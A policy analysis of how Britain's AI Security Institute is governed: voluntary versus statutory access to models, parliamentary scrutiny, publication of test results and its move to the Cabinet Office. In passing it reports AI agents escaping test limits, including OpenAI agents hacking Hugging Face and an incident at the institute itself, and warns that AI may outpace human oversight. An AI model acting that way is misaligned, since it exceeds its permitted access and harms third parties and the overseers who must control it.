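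In July another MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. She did not mention a bill. In October a peer asked about binding regulatory functions for the institute. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, gave much the same answer and added that the government was committed to preparing Britain for the changes AI would bring.

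Regulating AI at the point of use is sensible for most products. The medicines regulator can judge a diagnostic tool, and the financial regulator can judge software that approves loans. But this approach doesn't answer the MP's and the peer's question, because a general-purpose model has no single point of use, and its most serious dangers, such as helping a hacker or escaping its developer's control, can arise before any regulated business has bought it. Ministers left room for exceptions by saying "most" AI systems, but they did not explain what would happen to the few that the institute tests.

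By late 2026 ministers were more open to new rules but had not committed to any. On 23 September Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Five days later, at the Labour conference, Narayan called testing "good but clearly insufficient" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). He was arguing for stronger defences against AI, not for powers to demand access to it.

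### Leaving access voluntary

Supporters of the present arrangement can point to what it has produced. The institute's early access to Mythos in spring 2026 is the best example, because even the European Union's AI Office, which had a law behind it, did not get any. (The AI Office was not due to get its enforcement powers over general-purpose models until that August, so the comparison is not entirely fair.)

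The better argument for voluntary cooperation is that the institute needs companies to share more than a law can easily require. A law can make a company hand over a model and documents, but it is much harder to write one that makes an engineer explain over the phone why a safeguard fails, or volunteer that an earlier version behaved strangely. A company under a legal duty will ask its lawyers what the duty requires and may do no more than that. A legal definition of access could also go out of date quickly.

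British law also has limited reach. In *Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee itself noted that American and Chinese companies, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model in the country, but a company might then launch there later, as some technology companies have done in Europe, and British businesses would have to wait while businesses elsewhere used the model.

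Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to depend less on early access, whatever the law requires. They suggest that it help build an industry of private British testing firms. The institute would help set the requirements for testing AI in critical national infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service, which checks the competence of testing bodies, would certify the firms that met them. This would give Britain some influence as a customer, because a developer that wanted to sell to a power company would have to let a certified firm examine its model. The scheme would do little about models that developers kept for internal use.

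### Powers for the institute

ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to turn the institute into an independent regulator with authority to set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. When it made the proposal, it expected DSIT, a ministry the government has since abolished, to sponsor the regulator.

The main argument for giving the institute legal powers is that it already has the expert staff. Its researchers know what to ask for and can tell when a company has given them a weaker version of what they need. A new regulator would have to recruit from the same tiny group of specialists and would probably take years to become as good. Meanwhile, the institute would keep finding problems that it could not make anyone fix. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie responds to people who think the institute already provides enough protection by arguing that it cannot compel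 a company to engage with it, and that if it found a serious risk, it could only advise the developer to reduce it.

Legal powers would also make the institute less dependent on the companies' goodwill. It currently needs a company's permission to test the next model, which gives it a reason to soften its report on the current one. There is no evidence that it has done so, but a legal right to test new models would remove most of that incentive.

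But as a regulator, the institute would have to give companies notice, hear their objections and be ready to defend its decisions in court, which would slow down an organisation that values speed. Its researchers could no longer report a worrying but uncertain result without thinking about the legal consequences. It would also enforce standards using its own tests, so a company that disputed a result would be appealing to the people who produced it.

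### A separate regulator with the institute as adviser

Separating regulation from testing would avoid some of these problems. A regulator could demand access and restrict a release, while AISI would run tests and explain the results. The Tony Blair Institute, which opposed making AISI a regulator, comes closest to this position. It wanted a narrow law on frontier AI safety, with AISI developing testing methods, promoting them internationally and supporting outside assessments of developers' safety practices.

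In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and peers, also called for a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) is mostly about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy when an AI system harms them. A regulator with such a wide remit would have little expertise of its own in hacking or biological weapons, so it would need the institute's advice on them.

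Aviation has a similar division of labour. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why an aircraft crashed, and the Civil Aviation Authority decides what airlines must do about it. The law restricts what investigators may disclose from witness statements, so that pilots will speak frankly. A similar rule could let AI companies talk openly to the institute, while requiring the institute to pass the most dangerous findings to the regulator.

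Without such a rule, the separation would not mean much, because a company would know that anything it told the institute could reach the regulator within a day. The two bodies might also compete for staff or publicly disagree about a test. Even so, this design seems the most promising of the three if ministers want legal powers at all, because the institute could start advising a regulator without changing how it works. The hard part would be staffing the regulator with people skilled enough to know when to reject the institute's advice.

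### What the Commons committee found

MPs had begun to doubt voluntary commitments before the full extent of the American request was known. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In a House of Commons letter on 4 September, which also raised Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic, Dame Chi Onwurah asked Narayan whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough or whether he was considering statutory requirements.

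Byrne's committee held its hearing on 13 October, two days after news that access had returned. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described the safety concerns that had led them to leave. The committee then put their evidence to policy chiefs from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and asked how the companies worked with the institute, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). De Zoete gave evidence after them, alongside Cat Little, the permanent secretary of the Cabinet Office.

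In *Guardrails for growth*, published five weeks later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called the institute's work invaluable but named three things that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee:

- access to new models before release
- disclosure of incidents
- action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe

The last of these is arguably the most serious. The September episode was about access, which diplomacy restored. But if the institute tested a model and found it dangerous, the government would have no legal means of stopping the company from releasing it.

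The committee found that, besides statutory powers over model access, Britain lacked a power to halt a deployment, independent verification of companies' safety claims and compulsory reporting of incidents. It also suggested a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, which would make them responsible for safety without requiring the state to approve each model. In its summary, the committee insisted that decisions about acceptable risk belong to the government, accountable to Parliament, but did not say which body should hold the new powers. That position fits a separate regulator better than a stronger institute, but rules out neither.

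Governments normally reply to such reports within two months, in this case by mid-January 2027. Burnham gave a partial answer on 30 November, when he set out four principles for an international agreement. One was independent verification, in which outside experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", could check how developers manage risks, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Byrne told him the principles echoed the committee's.

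Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's expertise to evaluate their models. He hoped to agree further measures with other countries during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. An international agreement could deal with the problem of jurisdiction, which a British statute could not, but it would take longer. It would also need the support of an American government that had recently told its companies not to give British testers access to their models.

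Byrne was already finding that companies limit what they disclose voluntarily. Anthropic had let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examine internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but the company removed confidential passages from the published report. Byrne asked for the full version, and on 4 December Anthropic refused in a letter that also praised its partnership with the institute. The company accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" but argued that the information could help its competitors (White, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Anthropic alone assessed that commercial risk, though it may well be right about it.

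### Would legal powers damage trust?

The main objection to giving the institute legal powers is that companies would stop confiding in it if it could compel them to cooperate. Other industries provide evidence on this because their regulators have such powers, and the closest British example is medicines.

After thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects around 1960, the government set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs. It started work in 1964 with no legal powers. The drug industry's trade associations promised that their members would not run clinical trials of a new medicine or sell it against the committee's advice, and companies sent the committee their data voluntarily. The committee was in much the same position as the institute, except that it reviewed the companies' evidence instead of running its own tests. Parliament replaced the arrangement with compulsory licensing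 under the Medicines Act 1968, which came into force in 1971.

Companies continued to submit their data once the law required it, and Britain kept a large drug industry. The law did little harm to trust, but it slowed clinical trials considerably. Companies now needed an official certificate before they could start a trial, and the paperwork took so long that many of them moved early trials abroad. The government corrected this in 1981 by introducing a faster route, which let a trial go ahead if officials did not object within 35 days.

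The Takeover Panel, which polices company takeovers, is a second example. It operated without legal powers from 1968 until 2006, when Britain had to give it a statutory basis to comply with a European directive. The panel can now demand documents and ask a court to enforce its rulings. Bankers and lawyers still ring its staff for confidential guidance, and the new powers seem to have changed these conversations little, probably because the panel rarely needs to use them.

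Both cases count against the idea that legal powers destroy trust, but they are weaker evidence than they look because drug companies and takeover bidders needed British approval to do business in Britain. A foreign AI company whose largest market is its home country could more easily do without that approval. The medicines regulator also depended less on trust than AI testers do, because it could judge a drug from its trial results, while testers need a developer's help to examine a model properly.

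The companies have not consistently opposed binding rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked American senators in 2023 to create an agency to license the most powerful models, though two years later he told them that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. In early December 2026 Amodei published five principles for AI safety legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. A company that asks for such laws could hardly call it a betrayal if the law required it to show its models to the institute.

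The objection is therefore much stronger against some powers than others. A power to block releases would make each test a potential legal dispute, and companies would prepare for one. But a duty to provide access for a fixed period before selling a model in Britain would mostly require what the leading companies already do. The duty would matter most for a company that had never volunteered access, or one that stopped when a test became inconvenient.

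A law covering only models sold in Britain would not have given the institute access to Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, because Anthropic was not selling that model there. A broader law, covering any company that does business in Britain, might have applied, but Anthropic would then have had to choose between complying with it and honouring a request from the US government, which had banned its exports that summer. The broader law might have strengthened Anthropic's case in Washington for sharing the model, but it could also have led the company to reduce its business in London.

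## Answering to ministers, Parliament and the public

The institute's director is a civil servant who acts for a minister, and the minister answers to MPs and peers for what the director does. Nobody at the institute answers to Parliament in their own right. While the institute was in DSIT, responsibility ran from the director through a director general to the permanent secretary, then to the technology secretary and Parliament. Since July 2026, Cabinet Office officials and ministers have replaced DSIT's in that chain.

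### What each link can demand

| Who asks | What they can demand | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent secretary | Business cases, spending records and explanations from the director | A minister can order spending to go ahead in writing |
| Ministers | Advice, test results and new priorities from officials, and the final say on publication | They must not ask officials to break the Civil Service Code, which requires honesty and impartiality |
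| Public Accounts Committee | A personal account from the permanent secretary of how the ministry spent its money | It examines how well ministers carried out a policy, not whether they chose the right one |
| Other select committees | Evidence and papers from ministers and officials, and a reply to each report | Officials speak under ministers' directions, and ministers need not accept any recommendation |

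MPs have the most trouble finding out how the institute's findings feed into ministers' decisions. Under long-standing Cabinet Office guidance, known as the Osmotherly rules, civil servants give evidence to committees on behalf of their ministers. The director can explain how a test worked, but he is not supposed to tell MPs what he advised ministers to do about the results, or whether he thinks they were right.

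Under the Civil Service Code, an institute researcher whose manager asked for a false result could complain within the ministry and then to the Civil Service Commission. But the Code would not help a researcher whose minister decided to keep a true result private.

Ministers also supervise one another through cabinet committees, whose decisions bind the whole government. In September 2026 Burnham abolished the digital and technology committee, which left no cabinet committee with a specific brief for science or technology, according to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office said he announced a new AI Cabinet Committee on 30 November and will chair it himself. So for most of the autumn the institute had a minister who attended cabinet but no group of ministers whose main job was to discuss its findings.

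As an arm's-length body, the institute would have had a board, an annual report and separate accounts. Board members could have questioned the director every month or two, and the public could often have read the minutes. The head of such a body is usually its accounting officer, so MPs could have questioned that person directly about money. An annual report has to appear even in bad years. The institute published four numbered progress reports between September 2023 and May 2024, and the series seems to have ended there. It has published plenty since, but it or its ministers chose the subjects and dates.

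### Questions, requests and audits

Any MP or peer can put a written question to a minister. On 19 November 2026 Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked the Foreign Office which parts of AI security the government would prioritise during its G20 presidency. She named the security of AI models, AI-assisted hacking and the protection of critical infrastructure as possibilities. Eight days later a junior minister, Chris Elmore, replied that the government wanted cooperation on "a broad range of AI-related priorities" and would give details after the G20 summit in Miami, according to UK Parliament's record of written questions. Burnham set out his four principles for an international agreement three days after that reply, before the summit.

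Elmore may not have known what the prime minister was about to announce, but his answer would have been accurate whatever the government was planning. Written questions work better when they ask for a date, a number or a sum of money, because it is then much easier to see when a minister has avoided answering.

Committee chairs can write to ministers too, and they often set a deadline and publish the reply. In a House of Commons letter of 4 September, Dame Chi Onwurah asked Kanishka Narayan what rules required companies to report AI incidents, and gave him two weeks to reply. Liam Byrne wrote to him on 16 September about the government's approach to regulation. Narayan replied within a week that he had not sent his cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject but had written an article for The Times, which he enclosed.

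Members of the public can request information under the Freedom of Information Act. A ministry normally has 20 working days to reply and can refuse a request that would take more than 24 hours of staff time. A request under the Act revealed the full extent of Matt Clifford's investments. The Act is less useful for finding out about tests of AI models, because officials can withhold commercially sensitive information if they judge that secrecy serves the public better. Anything GCHQ supplied is exempt regardless of the public interest. A person who disagrees with a refusal can appeal to the Information Commissioner and then to a tribunal, but this can take many months, and the company may have replaced the model by then.

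The National Audit Office could learn the most, because it has a legal right to see a ministry's papers, including those that officials would refuse to give a journalist. It audits each ministry's accounts every year and also investigates particular programmes. It published its investigation of the Vaccine Taskforce eight months after ministers launched it, but does not appear to have published one on the institute in more than three years. Its 2024 report on AI was about how ministries use the technology.

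The auditors are not allowed to question the merits of a policy, but they could ask for the figures that outsiders most lack: what a test costs, how many models the institute has had to skip, and how often a developer fixes what the testers find.

### What the accounts show

DSIT's audited accounts grouped spending under broad headings, so the public has had to rely on the figure of £66 million a year on the institute's website, which shows its funding rather than what it spent.

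The figure fits the other public estimate, the Tony Blair Institute's £400 million to the end of the decade. Six years at £66 million, from 2024–25 to 2029–30, comes to £396 million. If ministers planned the money this way, the budget is flat and inflation will reduce what it buys. At 2% annual inflation, £66 million in the last year would buy about what £60 million bought in the first.

Ministries publish lists of payments above £25,000, with the supplier's name, and notices of larger contracts. With patience, outsiders could use these to estimate what the institute pays certain companies, although officials may remove entries for security reasons. These records would not show how the institute divides its money between salaries, computing, grants and secret work, or whether it had any left at the end of the year.

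Recent announcements have made the institute's funding harder to follow. The Prime Minister's Office said in November that the Budget had put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. That is more than seven times the institute's annual funding, but there was no separate figure for testing. In September, ministers had announced £115 million for two new programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one on responding to incidents involving AI agents, without saying how much would go to the institute.

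An MP could ask how much the institute has spent each year since 2023 on pay, computing, grants and contracts. Little of this information would help a hostile state or embarrass a company.

### Who answered on 13 October 2026

In its early days, other people answered for the institute. Six days after the institute opened in November 2023, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee held a hearing on the governance of AI with Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the Bletchley Park summit, and Emran Mian, a director general in DSIT. A year later, Peter Kyle brought Mian and another director general, Alexandra Jones, to his first select committee appearance as technology secretary, in the House of Lords, according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024).

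By October 2026 the director was answering MPs' questions himself. Byrne's committee had invited the institute along with four AI companies, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) announced. The UK Parliament programme for 13 October lists three witnesses in the final session:

- Henry de Zoete, as the institute's director
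- Cat Little, as permanent secretary of the Cabinet Office, the institute's new ministry
- Alexandra Jones, as a director general in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade

De Zoete could describe the institute's work, and Little could answer for the ministry that ran it. Jones came from the only one of the two ministries that the committee formally examines. None of them could decide government policy, and the programme included no ministers, who could. Narayan had given his account the day before in a speech at Imperial College London, which the government published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). After the session, Byrne said that senior officials had admitted the government "has still not decided how or when it will act", according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee.

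This was still better scrutiny than in 2023, because MPs could question the person who ran the institute. But De Zoete appeared as a civil servant, so if he had thought ministers were moving too slowly, the rules would have discouraged him from telling the committee.

### Which committee is responsible

No Commons committee is clearly responsible for scrutinising the institute. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's formal remit is the spending, administration and policy of the business ministry and its public bodies, but the institute belongs to the Cabinet Office. Onwurah's committee, which used to cover DSIT, lost most of its remit when the ministry closed. Research Agenda reported that, under changes the Commons was due to agree on 14 September, it became the Science and Technology Committee and kept oversight only of the Government Office for Science. Onwurah therefore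 lost formal responsibility for the subject four days before her deadline for Narayan's reply.

The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee usually scrutinises the Cabinet Office, so it has the best formal claim to oversee the institute. But it deals mainly with the civil service and the constitution, which makes it an odd choice to examine technical findings such as whether an AI model can hack a power station.

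In practice, Byrne's committee is responsible for scrutinising the institute. It questioned the director, published the main parliamentary report on AI safety, and has opened a long-term inquiry that will return to unanswered questions. Narayan welcomed the committee's work in his September letter. His position makes its scrutiny easier, because he is a minister in both the Cabinet Office and the business ministry. If a later AI minister worked only in the Cabinet Office, the committee would have a weaker claim on that minister's time.

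MPs learned of some of these changes from the press before ministers told them. In August Onwurah complained that ministers had not confirmed press reports of where DSIT's teams were going, according to Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026). The UK government wrote to her committee about the changes on 8 September. Kyle (2025) had also been late in telling her about the institute's new name, writing to her ten days after he announced it at a conference in Munich.

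The Commons could settle the question by adding the institute to one committee's remit, which would need a vote but not an Act of Parliament. Secret work is harder to scrutinise because ordinary committees cannot normally see classified evidence. The Intelligence and Security Committee can, but its present remit dates from 2013, ten years before the institute existed.

### Who decides what to publish

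Ministers legally have the final say over what the institute publishes. The institute publishes a lot of technical work, and ministers probably do not read most of it beforehand. But it does not appear to have published a rule on who approves a test report, how long they may take, or whether a minister can ask for changes.

In February 2024 the institute said it would keep details of its methods confidential to stop people using them to manipulate the tests. It said it would publish selected results but leave out proprietary, sensitive and national security information. This is sensible, since a developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to pass them, and a full account of a successful attack would help criminals.

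Companies supply much of the proprietary information, and the detailed terms on which they let the institute test their models are not public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a developer may only correct factual errors in a draft report or may also delay the report and remove passages. Anthropic did remove passages from METR's published report on its research, though Anthropic's arrangement with the institute may be different.

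The institute has published many worrying results, including those for Claude Mythos Preview, so it does not release only good news. But readers cannot see how many tests it ran without publishing anything, or why. A yearly list would help, even without names, if it gave the number of models tested, the number of reports published and the general reason for each unpublished test.

It is also hard to tell a minister's opinions from the institute's findings. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament on 7 September about AI agents that had acted beyond their instructions over the summer. He cited the institute's finding, published in May, that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Readers can look up that result and dispute the method. But he also said that existing security measures and thorough monitoring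 would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents, without saying whether this was the institute's conclusion, the National Cyber Security Centre's or his own.

This matters because one of the incidents was the institute's own. Narayan told Parliament that the institute had stopped all relevant activity, investigated and published the results. He said it was now limiting its tests' internet access, monitoring them in real time and strengthening the barriers around models. The government deserves credit for putting this on the parliamentary record. But the institute investigated itself, and the minister who assessed the outcome was responsible for the institute. He did not mention an outside investigation, which a permanent secretary or an independent board could have commissioned. He also chose a written statement, so MPs could not question him on the spot as they could have after a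 statement in the Commons.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

Burnham's use of the institute's letter is the clearest public example of its advice reaching the top of government. De Zoete and Burnikell sent the four-page letter as the institute's directors on Sunday 29 November. The next day, Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, the only committee that regularly questions the prime minister. It includes the chairs of all the Commons select committees, according to its *Purpose, policy, pounds and pressures* (2026). When Byrne asked about AI systems advancing faster than people could make them safe, Burnham read out two passages from the letter.

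In the first passage, the directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could build better AI with no human involvement. In the second, they said they believed, but were highly uncertain, that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it. Elsewhere in the letter, they warned that safety techniques had significant limitations.

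Burnham then added his own view, that AI building AI without people had "come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript Byrne published, these words come after the end of the quotation from the letter, but Reuters attributed them to the institute in a report carried by The Straits Times. The mistake was easy to make because Burnham was commenting as he read aloud, but it meant that a politician's impression was reported as a scientific finding within hours.

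Burnham also mixed the letter with other evidence. In the same answer he cited a sharp rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks reported to the National Cyber Security Centre, and said his intervention had come from conversations with AI companies and other leaders as well as from the institute. His office wrote in its press release that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point", which is much more definite than "highly uncertain". A prime minister may reasonably act on an uncertain warning, but people who heard only the speech would have thought the institute was surer than it was.

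It did not help that the Prime Minister's Office published its press release at 3.14pm, ten minutes before de Zoete and Burnikell's letter. The government's website lists the letter as coming from the Prime Minister's Office and Burnham, who were its recipients. The institute also published the letter on its own website and named the directors, on a page whose footer still placed the institute in DSIT. That evening the government released a further two-page letter from the prime minister to the committee, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026).

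The letter can reasonably be read as a sign of independence. The directors signed a warning that was awkward for a government hoping to profit from AI, and they were open about their doubts. The full text also let anyone compare their words with the prime minister's, which is how people noticed the difference.

The letter shows dependence just as clearly, because it became public only because Burnham wanted it to, and at a time that suited him. He had already phoned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, and he told MPs that he had taken considerable advice before speaking. So the letter was probably part of an announcement his office was preparing. That does not make the findings less honest, but nobody had to resist pressure in order to publish them.

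A harder test would be a letter to a prime minister with an unwelcome conclusion, for example that a company about to invest in Britain had built an unsafe model. The directors may already have written such letters, but under the present arrangements neither the public nor the committee responsible for asking about them would know.

### The case for leaving ministers in charge

One argument for direct control is that it makes ministers responsible for the institute's mistakes. When an independent body makes a mistake, a minister can tell the Commons that somebody else made the decision. Narayan could not do that when the institute's own agents got out of hand, because the institute was part of his ministry. Direct control also keeps the institute under a government that voters can remove, which they cannot do with a board of experts. Burnham made a broader version of the argument on 30 November,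 when he said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public".

Direct control can also make a warning more useful. An outside body could not have made Burnham treat the letter's findings as his responsibility, although it could have published them without his help.

In practice, ministerial responsibility is weaker than this account suggests. Three prime ministers have been in office since the institute opened, so the minister who answers for a decision may not be the one who made it. Ministers also control much of the evidence that Parliament would need to judge them, because they have the final say on whether MPs hear about a test result.

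Byrne's committee holds that a government accountable to Parliament should decide which risks are acceptable. This is a strong argument for letting ministers decide what to do about a dangerous model, but a much weaker one for letting them decide whether the public finds out how dangerous it is.

Many official statisticians are civil servants inside ministries, yet senior statisticians decide what their figures contain and when to release them. Ministers usually see the figures no more than 24 hours before release, and must then defend their policies in public whether the figures are good or bad. The institute's director could have the same authority over test results, with exceptions for secrets and for information that companies supplied in confidence.

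The comparison has limits, since unemployment figures come out on a fixed timetable and do not depend on the goodwill of a foreign company. A developer might share less with the institute if it knew that a minister could not stop a report. An Act of Parliament also supports the statisticians' independence. Ministers could promise the institute's director similar independence without an Act, but a later minister could withdraw that promise just as easily.

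## What ministers can change without a law: the new name and the move to the Cabinet Office

Peter Kyle renamed the institute in February 2025, and Andy Burnham moved it to the Cabinet Office in July 2026. The House of Commons was in recess both times, but neither man needed its permission because ministers had set up the institute without a law.

The prime minister decides how to divide the government's work among ministries and usually informs Parliament in a short written statement. In June 2025, for example, Starmer moved responsibility for the government's own cyber security from the Cabinet Office to DSIT, "effective immediately" (Starmer, 2025, *Machinery of Government*).

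Ministers can rename or redirect the institute in an afternoon, because no Act gives it any duties and its staff are civil servants, whom the government can transfer between ministries. When an Act does give a duty to a particular minister, the government normally has to make a transfer of functions order, a form of secondary legislation, before another minister can take it over. It may also need an order to transfer property and contracts. Closing the institute would take longer, but only because ministers would have to end its contracts and find its staff other jobs or pay them redundancy.

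### Kyle's announcement in Munich

Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. MPs had gone into recess the day before. When they returned on 24 February, he made a written statement to the Commons and wrote to Dame Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which covered DSIT. The committee released the letter on 12 March, almost four weeks after the speech (*Correspondence from Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2025). The recess explains much of the delay, although Kyle could have written to her before he left for Munich.

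Kyle changed the institute's work as well as its name. Kyle (2025) told Onwurah that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other DSIT programmes covered. He had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models from any country, and he had launched a team there to study criminal uses of AI with the Home Office. Kyle could tell the institute what to do and inform Parliament afterwards, whereas ministers can give ARIA directions only on grounds of national security.

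In his written statement, Kyle said the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". This is only partly right, because in 2023 ministers made harm to society one of the four subjects of the institute's early evaluations, and the taskforce brought in two specialists to design tests for it.

But his choice of priorities is easy to defend. The institute had a small staff and could not study everything. Universities don't need secret information or access to unreleased models to investigate whether a hiring tool discriminates against women, but they cannot easily find out whether a model would help somebody make a nerve agent. Because the public pays for the institute, an elected minister also has a good claim to choose what it studies.

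How he did it is harder to defend. Ten weeks before he changed the institute's objectives himself, Kyle had told MPs that it should have long-term objectives in statute, safe from any minister, "including me". The timing also encouraged suspicion that he was trying to please the American government, because three days before the Munich announcement the American vice-president, JD Vance, had told an AI summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Kyle did not give that as a reason for the change, and the work he described, on weapons, hacking and loss of control, was still safety research by most definitions.

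Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group that is often critical of the industry, welcomed signs that the AI Security Institute might examine the risks of using AI in defence. But she warned that superficial checks, carried out in the name of security, could clear systems that were not ready, and she wanted evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships". DSIT had announced one such partnership, its memorandum with Anthropic, on the same day as the new name. The problem predated the name, because the institute had depended on companies for access from the start.

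Kyle's division of labour also depended on DSIT to cover the subjects he had taken away from the institute, but DSIT ceased to exist 17 months later.

### The abolition of DSIT

On 8 July 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and DSIT's permanent secretary, Emran Mian, about the ministry's work. Burnham became prime minister 12 days later, dismissed Kendall and abolished the ministry. The Commons had already left for the summer, according to the Hansard Society's *Parliament Matters Bulletin* (2026), so the first questions about these changes came from the House of Lords.

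Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked on 21 July what the abolition would mean for four organisations. The Lords Whips' *Oral Questions* (2026) lists the first as the "AI Safety Institute", the name Kyle had replaced. Baroness Anderson, answering for the Cabinet Office, said the government should not treat science and technology as "an isolated issue". City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’* reported that one peer used that phrase to describe the reorganisation and another warned that 12 months was an eternity in AI. The newspaper also reported that the idea had come from inside the Cabinet Office, the ministry that gained the institute, before Burnham's team approved it.

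Burnham divided DSIT's work among three ministries. The business ministry took science and innovation, the culture ministry took the Government Digital Service (GDS) and online safety, and the Cabinet Office took AI strategy, the use of AI in public services and the institute. In its fact sheet, the government explained that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy" and belonged where they could have the most direct impact.

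Ministries for science and technology rarely last long in Britain. The Ministry of Technology closed in 1970 after six years, and the Department for Innovation, Universities and Skills closed in 2009 after two (Patrick Diamond and Vijay Luthra, *What does a century of MoG changes tell us about Burnham’s approach*, Civil Service World). DSIT lasted about three and a half years. Ministers who put a permanent institute inside such a ministry should have expected to move it eventually.

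### Where the institute sits now

Burnham also created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet (OPMC) to bring together 10 Downing Street, a new office for regional growth called No 10 North, and the Cabinet Office teams that work directly for the prime minister and cabinet. The other teams stayed in a smaller Cabinet Office. Alex Thomas of the Institute for Government explains in *Burnham is right to create an Office of the Prime Minister* that both offices belong to what officials call the Cabinet Office family.

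The government's announcements differ on which part of government the institute belongs to. The fact sheet of 22 July put it in the Cabinet Office, but a press release two days later, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, put it in OPMC. Later events fit the fact sheet slightly better. The Cabinet Office announced the institute's new vice-chair in September, and the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary gave evidence to MPs alongside the institute's director in October. It is therefore safe to call the Cabinet Office the institute's ministry, but it is less clear whether the institute belongs to the part that serves the prime minister.

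The new AI Taskforce definitely belongs to OPMC, and the institute is not part of it. Its job is to direct the government's AI strategy and get more public services to use AI. These are the people with some responsibility for the institute, the taskforce or both:

| Person | Post | Connection with the institute |
|---|---|---|
| Andy Burnham | Prime minister | Receives its advice directly |
| Louise Haigh | First secretary of state and minister for the Cabinet Office | Senior minister in its ministry, and oversees OPMC with Burnham |
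| Kanishka Narayan | Minister for AI, in the Cabinet Office and the business ministry | Speaks for it in Parliament, and leads the taskforce |
| Antonia Romeo | Cabinet secretary, the head of the civil service | Runs OPMC, and the taskforce reports to her and Narayan |
| Cat Little | Permanent secretary of the Cabinet Office | Answers for the ministry that runs it |
| Lord Vallance | Chair of the taskforce, reporting to Burnham | None announced |
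| Ollie Ilott | Director general in charge of the taskforce | Was its first director |

In his previous job, Ilott was responsible for both the institute and the promotion of AI, according to his official DSIT profile, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. When Civil Service World reported his appointment to the taskforce in August, the government had not made clear whether the institute's director would still answer to him. If the director does, the official responsible for spreading AI through public services also manages the people who test it. Otherwise, the director has probably gained more direct access to Romeo and Narayan.

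Ministers modelled the new taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, as they had the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023. They praised the Vaccine Taskforce's "clear accountability to the Prime Minister". But its accountability was less clear below the chair, who answered to the prime minister while the staff answered to somebody else, and the new taskforce has the same split.

On 30 November Burnham added an AI Cabinet Committee, which he chairs, where ministers can settle disagreements between ministries. The Prime Minister's Office said the committee would "unlock the opportunities of AI" and manage the technology safely, but did not name its members or say whether the institute would present its findings there. Regular presentations by the institute would be useful because the ministers for health, energy and defence would all hear the same test results from the people who produced them.

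### The case for the centre

The most direct argument for the move is that the institute's warnings are useful only if somebody powerful acts on them. In DSIT, they had to pass through a fairly new ministry that struggled at first to influence the others. In the Cabinet Office, they start much closer to the prime minister. Narayan made this case in October, when he said Burnham had given him a seat at the cabinet table because the government took the risks of AI seriously. Narayan had been a junior minister in DSIT, so the seat was a big promotion for him.

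Diamond and Luthra argue more generally that anything affecting the whole of government has to be run from the centre. Their example is the Department for Exiting the European Union, which struggled because an ordinary ministry cannot direct other ministries. AI affects the whole of government too, since a model that can break into computer networks threatens hospitals, power stations and the benefits system at once. Erin Young of the Institute of Directors, a body for company leaders, suggests in the institute's *After DSIT* that the change could also help AI policy fit with energy and employment policy, and might even speed up AI regulation that applies across the economy.

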